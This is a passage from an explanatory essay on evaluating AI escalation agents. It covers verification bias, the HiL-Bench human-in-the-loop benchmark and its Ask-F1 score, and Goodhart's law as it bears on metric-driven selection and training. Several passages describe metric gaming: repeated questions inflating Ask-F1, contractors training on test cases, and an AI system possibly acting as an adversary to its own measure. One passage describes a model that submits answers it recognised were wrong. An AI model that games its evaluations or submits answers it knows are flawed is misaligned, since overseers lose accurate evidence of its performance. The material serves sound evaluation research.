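| Careful reviews | 400 | 400 | 375 |
| Cases needing a person that get a careful review | 320 | 288 | 350 |
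| Escalation F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

System B escalates the most cases that need a person, but it sends staff more than they can read, so the fewest of those cases get a careful review. System C misses 150 of them, yet it gets the most carefully reviewed. Once staff are overloaded, the number of these cases that get a careful review equals the total number of careful reviews multiplied by precision, and recall no longer affects it. If staff had time for 625 careful reviews, System B would do best.

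The capacity of 400 is invented, and overloaded staff would more likely read every file a little less carefully than read some well and ignore the rest. But the choice between B and C still depends on staff capacity, which the test doesn't measure. An agent that suited an organisation's staffing at the time of the test could be the wrong choice after a hiring freeze.

### Why live recall looks too good

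After release, the organisation may want to check that system A still performs as it did in the test. Staff look at every escalated case, so they can count how many needed a person, but nobody routinely looks at the cases the agent kept. A missed escalation is discovered only if something else reveals it, such as a complaint or an appeal.

Let v be the share of missed escalations that come to light. The recall that the organisation sees is then

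apparent recall = TP / (TP + v × FN)

If one miss in five is discovered, only 20 of system A's 100 misses are counted. Its measured recall is then 400 / 420, or 0.95, although its true recall is 0.80, and its measured F1 is 800 / 920, or 0.87. If no misses are discovered, its measured recall is perfect.

The same calculation for all three systems gives

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
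| True recall | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Apparent recall | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| True F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Apparent F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

C has the highest apparent F1 because most of its mistakes are in cases that nobody checks. B has the lowest because most of its mistakes are needless escalations, all of which staff see. A manager who compared the three systems on live figures would choose C, which misses the most people.

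Live figures can also hide a decline. Suppose that after an update, system A escalates a quarter fewer cases, both among those that need escalation and among those that don't. It then catches 300, misses 200 and needlessly escalates 75. Its true F1 falls to 0.69, well below the gate. But because only one miss in five comes to light, its apparent F1 is 0.84, and staff may welcome having fewer files to read.

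Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Suppose doctors want to know how well a quick test detects a disease that only a biopsy can confirm. They will mostly biopsy patients who tested positive. Few patients who have the disease but tested negative ever get a biopsy, so the test's measured sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is too high.

In machine learning, the related term is selective labels, which describes data in which the decision under study also determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The standard example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will commit another offence before trial only if a judge releases him, so the records can't show what the detained defendants would have done. For an escalation agent, the gap is in the cases it doesn't escalate, because staff find out whether a case needed a person mainly when the agent has escalated it.

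If the organisation knew v, it could easily correct the figure. For example, 20 known misses and a v of 0.2 imply 100 misses in all. But to estimate v, somebody has to examine cases that the agent kept, for instance in a random audit sample. Complaints are a poor substitute because some people are much more likely to complain than others. The case of the man applying for housing benefit may become one of the 20 known misses if a caseworker helps him appeal, but it probably won't if he can't read the letter. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar fault in stroke data, which included only the strokes of people who reached a doctor.

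Precision can be inflated too, because reviewers know the agent escalated a case when they judge whether it needed a person. If they tend to accept the agent's decision, they will count needless escalations as correct, and the live F1 will rise further.

### HiL-Bench: hiding the gaps on purpose

Researchers can know how many gaps an agent missed if they create the gaps themselves. Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI systems, did this with HiL-Bench. They took tasks that leading models could already do and removed some of the necessary information or made it unclear. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 gaps, which they call blockers, with three to five in each task. Half the tasks are software engineering, and half are text-to-SQL, in which the agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query.

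A fact is missing in 42% of the blockers. For example, one question about the number of "quick" pit stops in motor races leaves out how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, because people disagree about which countries count. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that includes the names of southern ones. Human checkers rejected any blocker that had more than one right answer or whose answer an agent could guess or look up.

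The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than a person to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets only the words "irrelevant question". In a check against human judgments, the tool wrongly rejected about 9% of the relevant questions.

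Ask-F1 combines two quantities:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HiL-Bench's score resembles escalation F1, but it counts questions within a task rather than whole cases. The agent also keeps the task after it gets its answer. HiL-Bench therefore tests whether an agent notices a missing fact, but it provides little evidence about cases where a person should make the decision because it requires judgment.

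Elfeki and colleagues also measured task completion, which they count as a correct solution in at least one of three attempts. To make sure that the blockers mattered, they kept only tasks that the reference models completed at most 5% of the time without asking and that at least one model completed about 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. They then let four models decide for themselves when to ask. The text-to-SQL results were

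| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |

and the software results were

| Model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
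|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

All four models did far worse when they had to notice missing information themselves. An ordinary benchmark gives the agent everything it needs, so it would have produced only the full-information results.

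On text-to-SQL, the models rank in the same order by Ask-F1 and by completion. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion but the lowest Ask-F1, so a team that chose its software agent by Ask-F1 would have rejected it.

Claude's low score comes from its low precision. It asked 4.7 questions per software task, while the other models asked between 1.5 and 2.7, and most of its questions were irrelevant. Irrelevant questions waste a person's time but don't stop the agent from finishing the task. Claude's recall was the second highest of the four. Average recall also doesn't show how the resolved blockers are spread across tasks. If every task has four blockers, an agent that resolves all of them in half the tasks and none in the rest has 50% recall and can complete half the tasks. An agent that resolves two blockers in every task has the same recall but will complete almost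 none. This may partly explain Claude's results.

The software completion figures rest on small counts. The percentages fit a test on 100 tasks better than one on all 150, since 3.0% of 150 would be four and a half tasks. If so, Claude completed 12 tasks, Gemini 7, and the GPT models 3 and 2. Claude's lead over Gemini could easily be chance. Its lead over the GPT models is harder to attribute to chance, particularly since their 2% and 3% are no better than the selection rule allowed a model to score without asking anything.

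The reported Ask-F1 values for software are also lower than the harmonic means of the precision and recall beside them. For Gemini, the harmonic mean of 56.6% and 38.2% is 45.6%, but the reported value is 41.6%. The other three values are between 1.6 and 3 points too low. Averaging the F1 of each task, instead of calculating F1 from average precision and recall, would produce a difference in this direction. The four models rank in the same order with either set of values.

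An earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also shows two models with similar completion rates but different Ask-F1 scores. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed about 20% of all tasks, while Ask-F1 was 30% for GLM and 43% for Gemini. Gemini resolved more blockers per task, but GLM more often turned the answers it got into a finished solution. The same page gives a range of 1% to 9% for software completion, although the paper reports 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is another reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

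A model can notice a problem and still not act on it. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. One group contained only 20 runs, all database tasks that Claude failed when it had no way to ask for help. In 45% of them, Claude recognised that it was stuck or that its answer was wrong, but submitted the answer anyway. When it had a tool for asking for help, the share was still 40%. The GPT models more often didn't suspect that anything was missing, so being able to ask changed little for them.

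### Does Ask-F1 prevent gaming?

Elfeki and colleagues say the structure of Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". In their example, an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

This is true if the other 46 questions are irrelevant. But if they repeat questions the agent has already had answered, the published definition still counts them as relevant, because they target blockers on the list. Precision is then 100%, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 0.89, even though the person had to answer 50 questions and the agent learned only four things. The published formula therefore doesn't penalize repeated questions, though the scoring software may treat them differently, and excluding them would be easy.

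Ask-F1 can also discourage a question the agent should ask. Suppose an agent has resolved three of four blockers without wasting a question, for an Ask-F1 of 0.86. If one more question resolves the last blocker, the score rises to 1, and if it misses, the score falls to 0.75. Asking therefore raises the expected score only if the question has more than a 43% chance of success. That threshold is half the current score, which is the rule Lipton and colleagues proved for ordinary F1. Yet without the last answer, the agent will almost certainly fail the task. An agent trained to maximise Ask-F1 would often score better by guessing than by asking.

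Elfeki and colleagues did not reward Ask-F1 directly in their training experiment because they considered it too sparse a signal. The agent received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding one more therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a blocker is above about 15%. This reward encourages asking much more strongly than Ask-F1 does, and it closes the loophole for repeated questions.

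In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, on 120 tasks in each domain and tested it on 30 others. Precision, recall and completion all improved. Their blog post on the benchmark reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on text-to-SQL and 17 on software. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking for help with software, and vice versa.

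The result is encouraging, and it counts against the idea that optimising for a measure always makes it a worse measure. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen tasks that an agent could hardly ever complete without the hidden answers, so better asking was very likely to mean more finished tasks. The test was also small, with thirty tasks per domain. And since the reward differed from Ask-F1, the experiment doesn't show what would happen to an agent trained on Ask-F1 itself.

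Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty", but it may have learned a simpler rule, which is to always assume something is missing. That assumption is always right in HiL-Bench because every task has at least three blockers. The transfer between domains doesn't rule this out, because the assumption holds in both. Adding tasks with nothing missing would help to separate the two explanations and make the test more like system A's work, in which 95% of cases don't need a person.

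Changing an agent's instructions can have a similar effect without any training. Trinh and colleagues told coding agents that they must ask questions and would fail the task if they didn't. Combined with a ban on inferring answers from existing code, this warning raised the completion rate of Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the best set of instructions raised completion only from 3% to 15%. The warning is accurate in HiL-Bench, where an agent that doesn't ask will nearly always fail, but it could make a benefits agent ask far too many questions about ordinary claims.

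Newer models score far higher. By October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. The leaderboard's summary doesn't name the measure, but the earlier version ranked models by completion, with Claude Opus 4.7 first at 27.67. If the measure is the same, the collapse that Elfeki and colleagues found in every model they tested is much smaller in the best new models. The summary doesn't include Ask-F1, so it doesn't show whether Muse Wonder 1.0 typically asks a few questions per task or many.

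## Why does a metric part from its goal once people aim at it?

Suppose an agent keeps scoring just under 0.80 on escalation F1 and its team tries to raise the score. The team can build more variants, move the cut-off, rewrite the instructions or pay a contractor. Each can weaken the link between escalation F1 and what the organisation wants, but for different reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these reasons into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They start from a case much like a deployment gate, set by somebody who can't observe the goal directly.

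### Regressional: the winner was partly lucky

The simplest model of a proxy is

metric = goal + error

The error in a score is anything that changes the score without changing how well the agent meets the goal, such as a test that happens to contain cases the agent finds easy. A team that tests many variants and keeps the high scorers selects for luck as well as quality, so the agents it keeps are, on average, worse than their scores indicate.

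If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, it's easy to calculate how much worse. Let μ be the average of the goal across all variants, and let the error average zero. The best estimate of the goal is then a straight line in the score, with slope k equal to the covariance of goal and metric divided by the variance of the metric. Because the error is independent of the goal, that covariance is just Var(goal), so

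expected goal = μ + k × (score − μ)

k = Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

The factor k is the square of the correlation between metric and goal. Since k is less than 1, the estimate lies between the score and the average.

Suppose for now that the goal is an agent's true F1, the score it would get on an endless supply of cases. Suppose also that the true F1 of the team's variants averages 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On a test like system A's, with 500 cases that need a person, chance alone gives the measured F1 a standard deviation of about 0.013. Then k = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.00017), or 0.70, and a variant that scores 0.80 has an expected true F1 of 0.788. If the test had only 1,000 cases, 50 of which needed a person, k would be about 0.19, and a variant with the same score would have an expected true F1 of 0.767, barely above the 0.76 expected of a variant picked at random.

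*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the larger test, the team could require a score of 0.817, at which the expected true F1 is 0.80. In the smaller test, the corrected threshold would be about 0.98, which none of these variants is likely to reach. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect cannot be avoided. Both claims are right, because the correction gives an unbiased estimate but can't identify which high scorers were lucky.

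A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, because no relationship has collapsed. The same straight line described the variants before the team selected any.

### Extremal: high scores lie in unfamiliar territory

An organisation learns how a score relates to its goal from the agents it has already seen. Strong pressure to raise the score can produce agents unlike these, and the relationship may not hold for them. It may have been a simplification that was accurate only in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge was built to measure.

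Staff time can create such a boundary. Suppose again that staff have time to review only 400 escalated cases carefully. Four agents, tested on the usual 10,000 cases, might then perform like this:

| Escalated cases | Correct escalations | Escalation F1 | Cases needing a person that get a careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 400 | 320 | 0.71 | 320 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 320 |
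| 600 | 450 | 0.82 | 300 |

A higher F1 means more careful reviews only up to 400 escalations. Above that, the agent with the highest F1 gets fewer people a careful review than the one that scores 0.71. A team that had seen only the first two agents in the table would have no sign of this change and would conclude that a higher F1 means more careful reviews. *Embedded Agency* points out that such changes are harder to anticipate than regressional effects because they can be sharp.

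### Causal: raising the score doesn't act on the goal

A metric and a goal can be correlated because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers might tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. Selecting for length then makes answers longer but no better.

In the running example, the shared cause might be clear written policies. They help an agent both recognise cases that need a person and handle ordinary claims correctly, so agents with a high F1 have usually handled ordinary claims well too. If a team reaches 0.80 by adjusting the cut-off, the policies stay the same and the agent handles ordinary claims no better than before. Dropping the hardest cases from the test is a cruder way to raise the score, because it changes only the score.

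If the team instead rewrites the policies, both the score and the service improve. The correlation between them may still fall, because the new agents all have equally clear policies and the remaining differences in F1 come from other things. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, after which scores on two different tests are likely to correlate less. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't prove that aiming at the metric did harm.

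### Adversarial: somebody else has a different goal

Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth mechanism requires a second party. The familiar version is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful. In the story, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people began breeding cobras. If an organisation pays a contractor when an agent's score reaches 0.80, the contractor has a reason to find the cheapest way to reach it, which may be to train the agent on the test cases.

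The second party can exploit a metric without cheating or being paid for the score. Suppose the supplier of the agent also sells review software and charges for each escalated case. The supplier knows the gate's rule and has versions of the agent that behave like systems A, B and C, all with an F1 of 0.80. It submits B because B escalates the most cases and so earns it the most money, and the gate still works exactly as its designers intended.

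*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and the category does include people who act in all three of the other ways. But it matters when choosing a remedy, because a contractor may look for a way around any test cases an organisation adds, while luck doesn't change in response to them. The AI system itself could in principle be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments are unlikely to capture this because its models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and that its results might not hold for models that are.

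### When a few errors are very large

In the regressional example, the highest scorer was still the best choice, even though its score was too high. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail, so errors of ten standard deviations practically never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, very large errors are rare but not negligible.

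A simplified example shows why the tail matters. Suppose a team has 1,000 variants whose true F1 is spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80. The test measures 990 of them exactly. The other ten are of average quality, but they were trained on some of the test answers, which adds 0.15 to their scores.

| Variants kept, by test score | Average true F1 |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.750 |
| Top 500 | 0.775 |
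| Top 100 | 0.791 |
| Top 20 | 0.775 |
| Top 10 | 0.750 |

Selecting by score helps at first, because most high scorers are good. But the top ten are the ten variants with leaked answers, and they are no better than variants chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results of this kind. They assume the error is independent of the goal and examine what happens to the goal as the threshold rises without limit.

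| Error | Goal | Expected goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Rises, then stays level |
| Power law | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Rises, then falls back to the average |

With normally distributed errors, the correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers approaches zero, but extremely slowly. Exponential errors are memoryless, so however large an error already is, the expected additional error is the same. Once the threshold is so high that even a perfect candidate needs a large error to reach it, a still higher score gives no further information about the goal. With power-law errors, the very top scores come from enormous errors, and a candidate with such an error needs hardly any quality to reach them.

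A high correlation between a metric and its goal is not enough to show that hard selection on the metric is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rule of thumb of keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. That share is about half if ρ is 0.9 and 14% if ρ is 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until only about one candidate in 50 billion is kept.

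Heavy tails can also make a metric more reliable at high scores. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, an exceptional score probably belongs to an exceptional candidate. Even when the error has the heavier tail, selection may become harmful only when it is extremely strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples where both follow power laws, this happens only when about one candidate in four million is selected.

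The theorems don't apply exactly here, because F1 cannot exceed 1, so its errors can't follow a power law, and no team raises its threshold without limit. They are more useful as a guide to which errors to look for. Sampling luck on a large test is nearly normally distributed, but leaked answers, scoring bugs and mislabelled batches greatly affect a few variants, so they are more likely to cause problems among the top-scoring variants.

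### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

In the leak example, the top ten variants had average true F1. If the leak had instead affected the ten worst variants, perhaps because careless developers both leaked the answers and built poor agents, the top ten would have an average true F1 of about 0.70, the lowest possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in general, there is no limit to how bad the selected candidates can be. They construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet stricter selection makes the expected goal infinitely bad. Only the tail of the error's distribution varies, and it is heavier for worse candidates.

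Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this kind of dependence and distinguish four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The metric stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
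| Strong | The expected goal approaches its minimum |

"Strong" has a stricter definition in this table than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper. A power-law error that returns the goal to its average is strong by their definition but only weak in this table.

When goal and error are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence changes the amount of shrinkage but usually not the outcome. If c is the covariance of goal and error, the slope becomes

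k = (Var(goal) + c) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2c)

Suppose the goal has variance 4 and the error has variance 1. If the two are independent, k is 0.80. If c is 1, so that better agents also tend to get errors that raise their scores more, k falls to 0.71, because error makes up more of any high score. If c is −1, k is 1 and the scores need no correction. As long as the goal varies more than the error, k is positive and the outcome is benign.

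If the error varies more, k can become negative. With a variance of 1 for the goal and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, k is −0.25, so an agent with an above-average score is probably below average on the goal. But here the metric was negatively correlated with the goal across all agents from the start, and a team could have discovered this before setting a target.

The heavy-tailed case gives less warning. Majka and El-Mhamdi take a goal that averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and make large errors more likely for candidates with a low goal. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. This is the strong outcome, and surprisingly it arrives faster when the tail is lighter. A threshold ten times as high divides the expected goal by about 100 if b is 3 and by about 1,000 if b is 4, because with a lighter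 tail only extremely bad candidates still produce errors large enough to pass. So heavier tails aren't always worse, and a team would need to know how its errors relate to quality as well as how large they can get.

This relation could arise if a system changes the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 simple recommendation algorithms and chose among them with a measure that underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the real goal, but the algorithm it ranked highest achieved less than 2% of what the best one did. They acknowledge that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice. But it does show that a test on a fixed set of old cases might miss the problem, because old cases don't react to the system.

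### Why the qualities that nobody measures get worse

We have so far treated the unmeasured part of the goal as an error that happens to a candidate, but people often actively give it up. If better hand-overs take time that a team needs to raise F1, the hand-overs will get worse even if nobody wants them to.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but tells a machine about only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a lowest possible value. The machine raises its proxy, which depends only on the attributes it was told about, as far as the resource allows.

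If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have reached the maximum.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy score is highest when the two measured attributes are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which gives a total of only 14.1. A system that starts with high diversity and well-being can therefore improve at first and still end up worse than it began.

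Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit when a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, for any level of harm, the machine will eventually do at least that much if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this result explains less than it seems to. Under the theorem, optimising the proxy would be harmful if the minimum were low enough, but in a real case the minimum may not be that low. In his example, a person values happiness and beauty equally, and the proxy contains only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 units of each but better than starting with 2 of each. The theorem also excludes goals that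 limit how bad things can get, although proxies clearly fail in those cases too. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also mentions a concern about whether the results apply to real settings.

Neth's simpler condition is that some quality the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every possible situation in which that quality is at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are now. This follows almost directly from the first theorem, so most of the argument rests on the condition, but an organisation can at least ask whether it holds. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

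### Ten weeks to divide

Suppose a team has ten weeks to prepare each release and divides them between escalation decisions and hand-overs. A good hand-over gives the reviewer a complete file with a clear question. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns:

escalation F1 = 0.60 + 0.08 × √(weeks spent on escalation)

share of complete files = 0.40 + 0.15 × √(weeks spent on hand-overs)

If precision and recall are equal, the agent correctly escalates 500 × F1 of the 500 cases that need a person. Multiplying that number by the share of complete files gives the number of people whose case reaches a reviewer with a complete file.

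| Weeks on escalation | Weeks on hand-overs | Escalation F1 | Complete files | People well served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.74 | 80% | 294 |
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 69% | 276 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 40% | 171 |

The first row is about the best the team can do. If the organisation introduces the gate, the team moves to the second row, where the agent passes but serves fewer people well. A team that tries to get F1 as high as possible ends in the third row, where hand-over quality is at its minimum, as the theorem predicts. Neth's condition holds for a team that starts in the first row, but not for one that has done no work, since an F1 of 0.60 with 40% complete files serves only 120 people well, and even the third row is better.

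### People with more than one task

The team in this example behaves like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine, but people often do useful work without a reward for it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even when their employers could measure part of their work and base pay on it. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but teachers also encourage curiosity and creative thinking, and might do less of this if only the scores affected their pay.

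Let B₁ be the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, and B₂ the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. Let d be the number of unmeasured hours a worker gives up for each extra measured hour that the reward brings about. If the measure has no random error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per measured hour becomes

reward = B₁ − d × B₂

The employer should pay what the extra hour is worth, minus the value of the work it displaces. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero, because tying pay to a noisy measure makes the worker's income uncertain.

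Suppose an hour on escalation decisions is worth 1 and an hour on hand-overs is worth 1.5. If each extra hour on escalation displaces half an hour on hand-overs, the best reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the best reward is −0.2, so the organisation would do better to discourage further work on F1, even though that work is useful in itself. The tasks can also support each other. If an extra hour on escalation makes hand-overs easier, and the team then spends half an hour more on them, d is −0.5 and the best reward is 1.75.

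Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger conclusion for cases where the measured task is worth nothing without the unmeasured one and workers care only about the total time they spend. The best contract then pays a fixed wage and no reward for measured performance, because even the smallest reward would move all the effort to the measured task. On a fixed wage, people who are willing to work some hours anyway don't mind how they divide them, so the employer can ask for the right division. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The owner also cares about courtesy and attention to detail, which a contract can't easily specify.

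In the ten-week example, a team on a fixed wage would accept a manager's request to spend three weeks on escalation and seven on hand-overs. A bonus for each point of F1 would give it a reason to spend all ten on escalation. This doesn't imply that an organisation should release agents without testing them, because it could keep the gate without tying bonuses or a contractor's fee to passing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A separate hand-over team couldn't shift its time to F1, although managers could still move staff between the teams.

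Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect evidence that fits their model, though none of it concerns AI teams. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. Fast-food companies let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives on sales or profit. They argue that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, while an employed manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

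### When aiming at a metric does no harm

The arguments about neglected qualities fail when measured and unmeasured qualities rise together. For example, making policies clearer raises F1 and also improves ordinary decisions. The HiL-Bench experiment may be another example, since a model that Elfeki and colleagues rewarded for asking useful questions also completed more tasks. A team can check for this by occasionally measuring hand-over quality, even if the gate doesn't use it. If the metric and hand-over quality both improve from one release to the next, aiming at the metric is probably not taking effort away from hand-overs.

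The arguments about error are weak when errors are light-tailed. An agent that wins a large, uncontaminated test partly through luck is still the best choice, and the organisation can simply expect a somewhat lower score in use. A score far above every other variant's is more suspicious, because it might come from a leak or a bug.

Harm is also less likely when pressure is weak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy raise the person's overall utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, and if the machine wastes nothing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which stronger optimisation of a proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of cases. These were small artificial problems with randomly generated rewards, so the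 figure is not an estimate for real systems, but it is evidence that the fall is not inevitable.

A gate with a fixed threshold limits the pressure to raise the score, unlike a competition for the highest one, because a team that has reached 0.80 has no further reason to take time from other work. In the ten-week example, moving from the best division of time to one that reaches the threshold means 18 fewer people get a well-prepared review, and moving from there to the highest possible F1 means another 105 go without one.

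## How much damage does choosing by a metric do, compared with training on it?

A team whose agent scores below 0.80 will try again, either by choosing among other finished agents or by training on the score. Choosing usually does less damage, because the team can only pick from the agents it happened to build, whereas training repeatedly changes the agent to raise its score. The difference shrinks when the team uses each score to design its next agent.

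### How often a weak agent passes

Suppose an agent's true F1 is 0.75 and the test has a standard error of 0.04, so measured scores typically differ from the true score by about 0.04. A test with 1,000 cases, 50 of which need a person, has a standard error of about this size. To pass the gate, the agent's measured score must be at least 0.05 too high, or 1.25 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens 11% of the time.

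A team that tests one such agent once therefore has a small chance of a false pass. If it tests n variants of this quality and their errors are independent,

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − 0.106)ⁿ

This comes to 67% for 10 variants and 89% for 20. The best of the 20 would score about 0.82 on average, although none has a true score above 0.75.

In practice the errors are seldom independent. A team's variants often share a language model and most of their instructions, so they tend to get the same cases right and wrong. If the test happens to suit one variant, it probably suits the others too, and each further attempt adds less new luck. The chance that at least one variant passes then depends on how strongly the errors are correlated:

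| Correlation between errors | 1 variant | 10 variants | 20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 42% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 27% | 33% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |

On average, about two of the 20 variants pass in every row. With highly correlated errors, fewer teams get a false pass, but those that do tend to get several at once, so a second passing variant does little to confirm the first.

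*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* presents evidence for this protection. It examines models for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. The models' predictions matched far more often than their accuracy alone would imply, and the paper proves that such similarity reduces overfitting, or fitting the chance features of a particular test.

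A larger test makes a lucky pass even less likely. System A's test has a standard error of about 0.013, so an agent with a true F1 of 0.75 would have to score nearly four standard errors above that to pass. The chance that at least one of 20 independent variants with that true F1 would do so is about 0.1%.

### Testing against a detector, or training against it

The 89% is the chance that a team whose variants are all weak gets a false pass. The chance that a passing agent is weak is a different figure, because it also depends on how many good agents the team builds. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this distinction to argue that choosing by a test and training on it have quite different effects.

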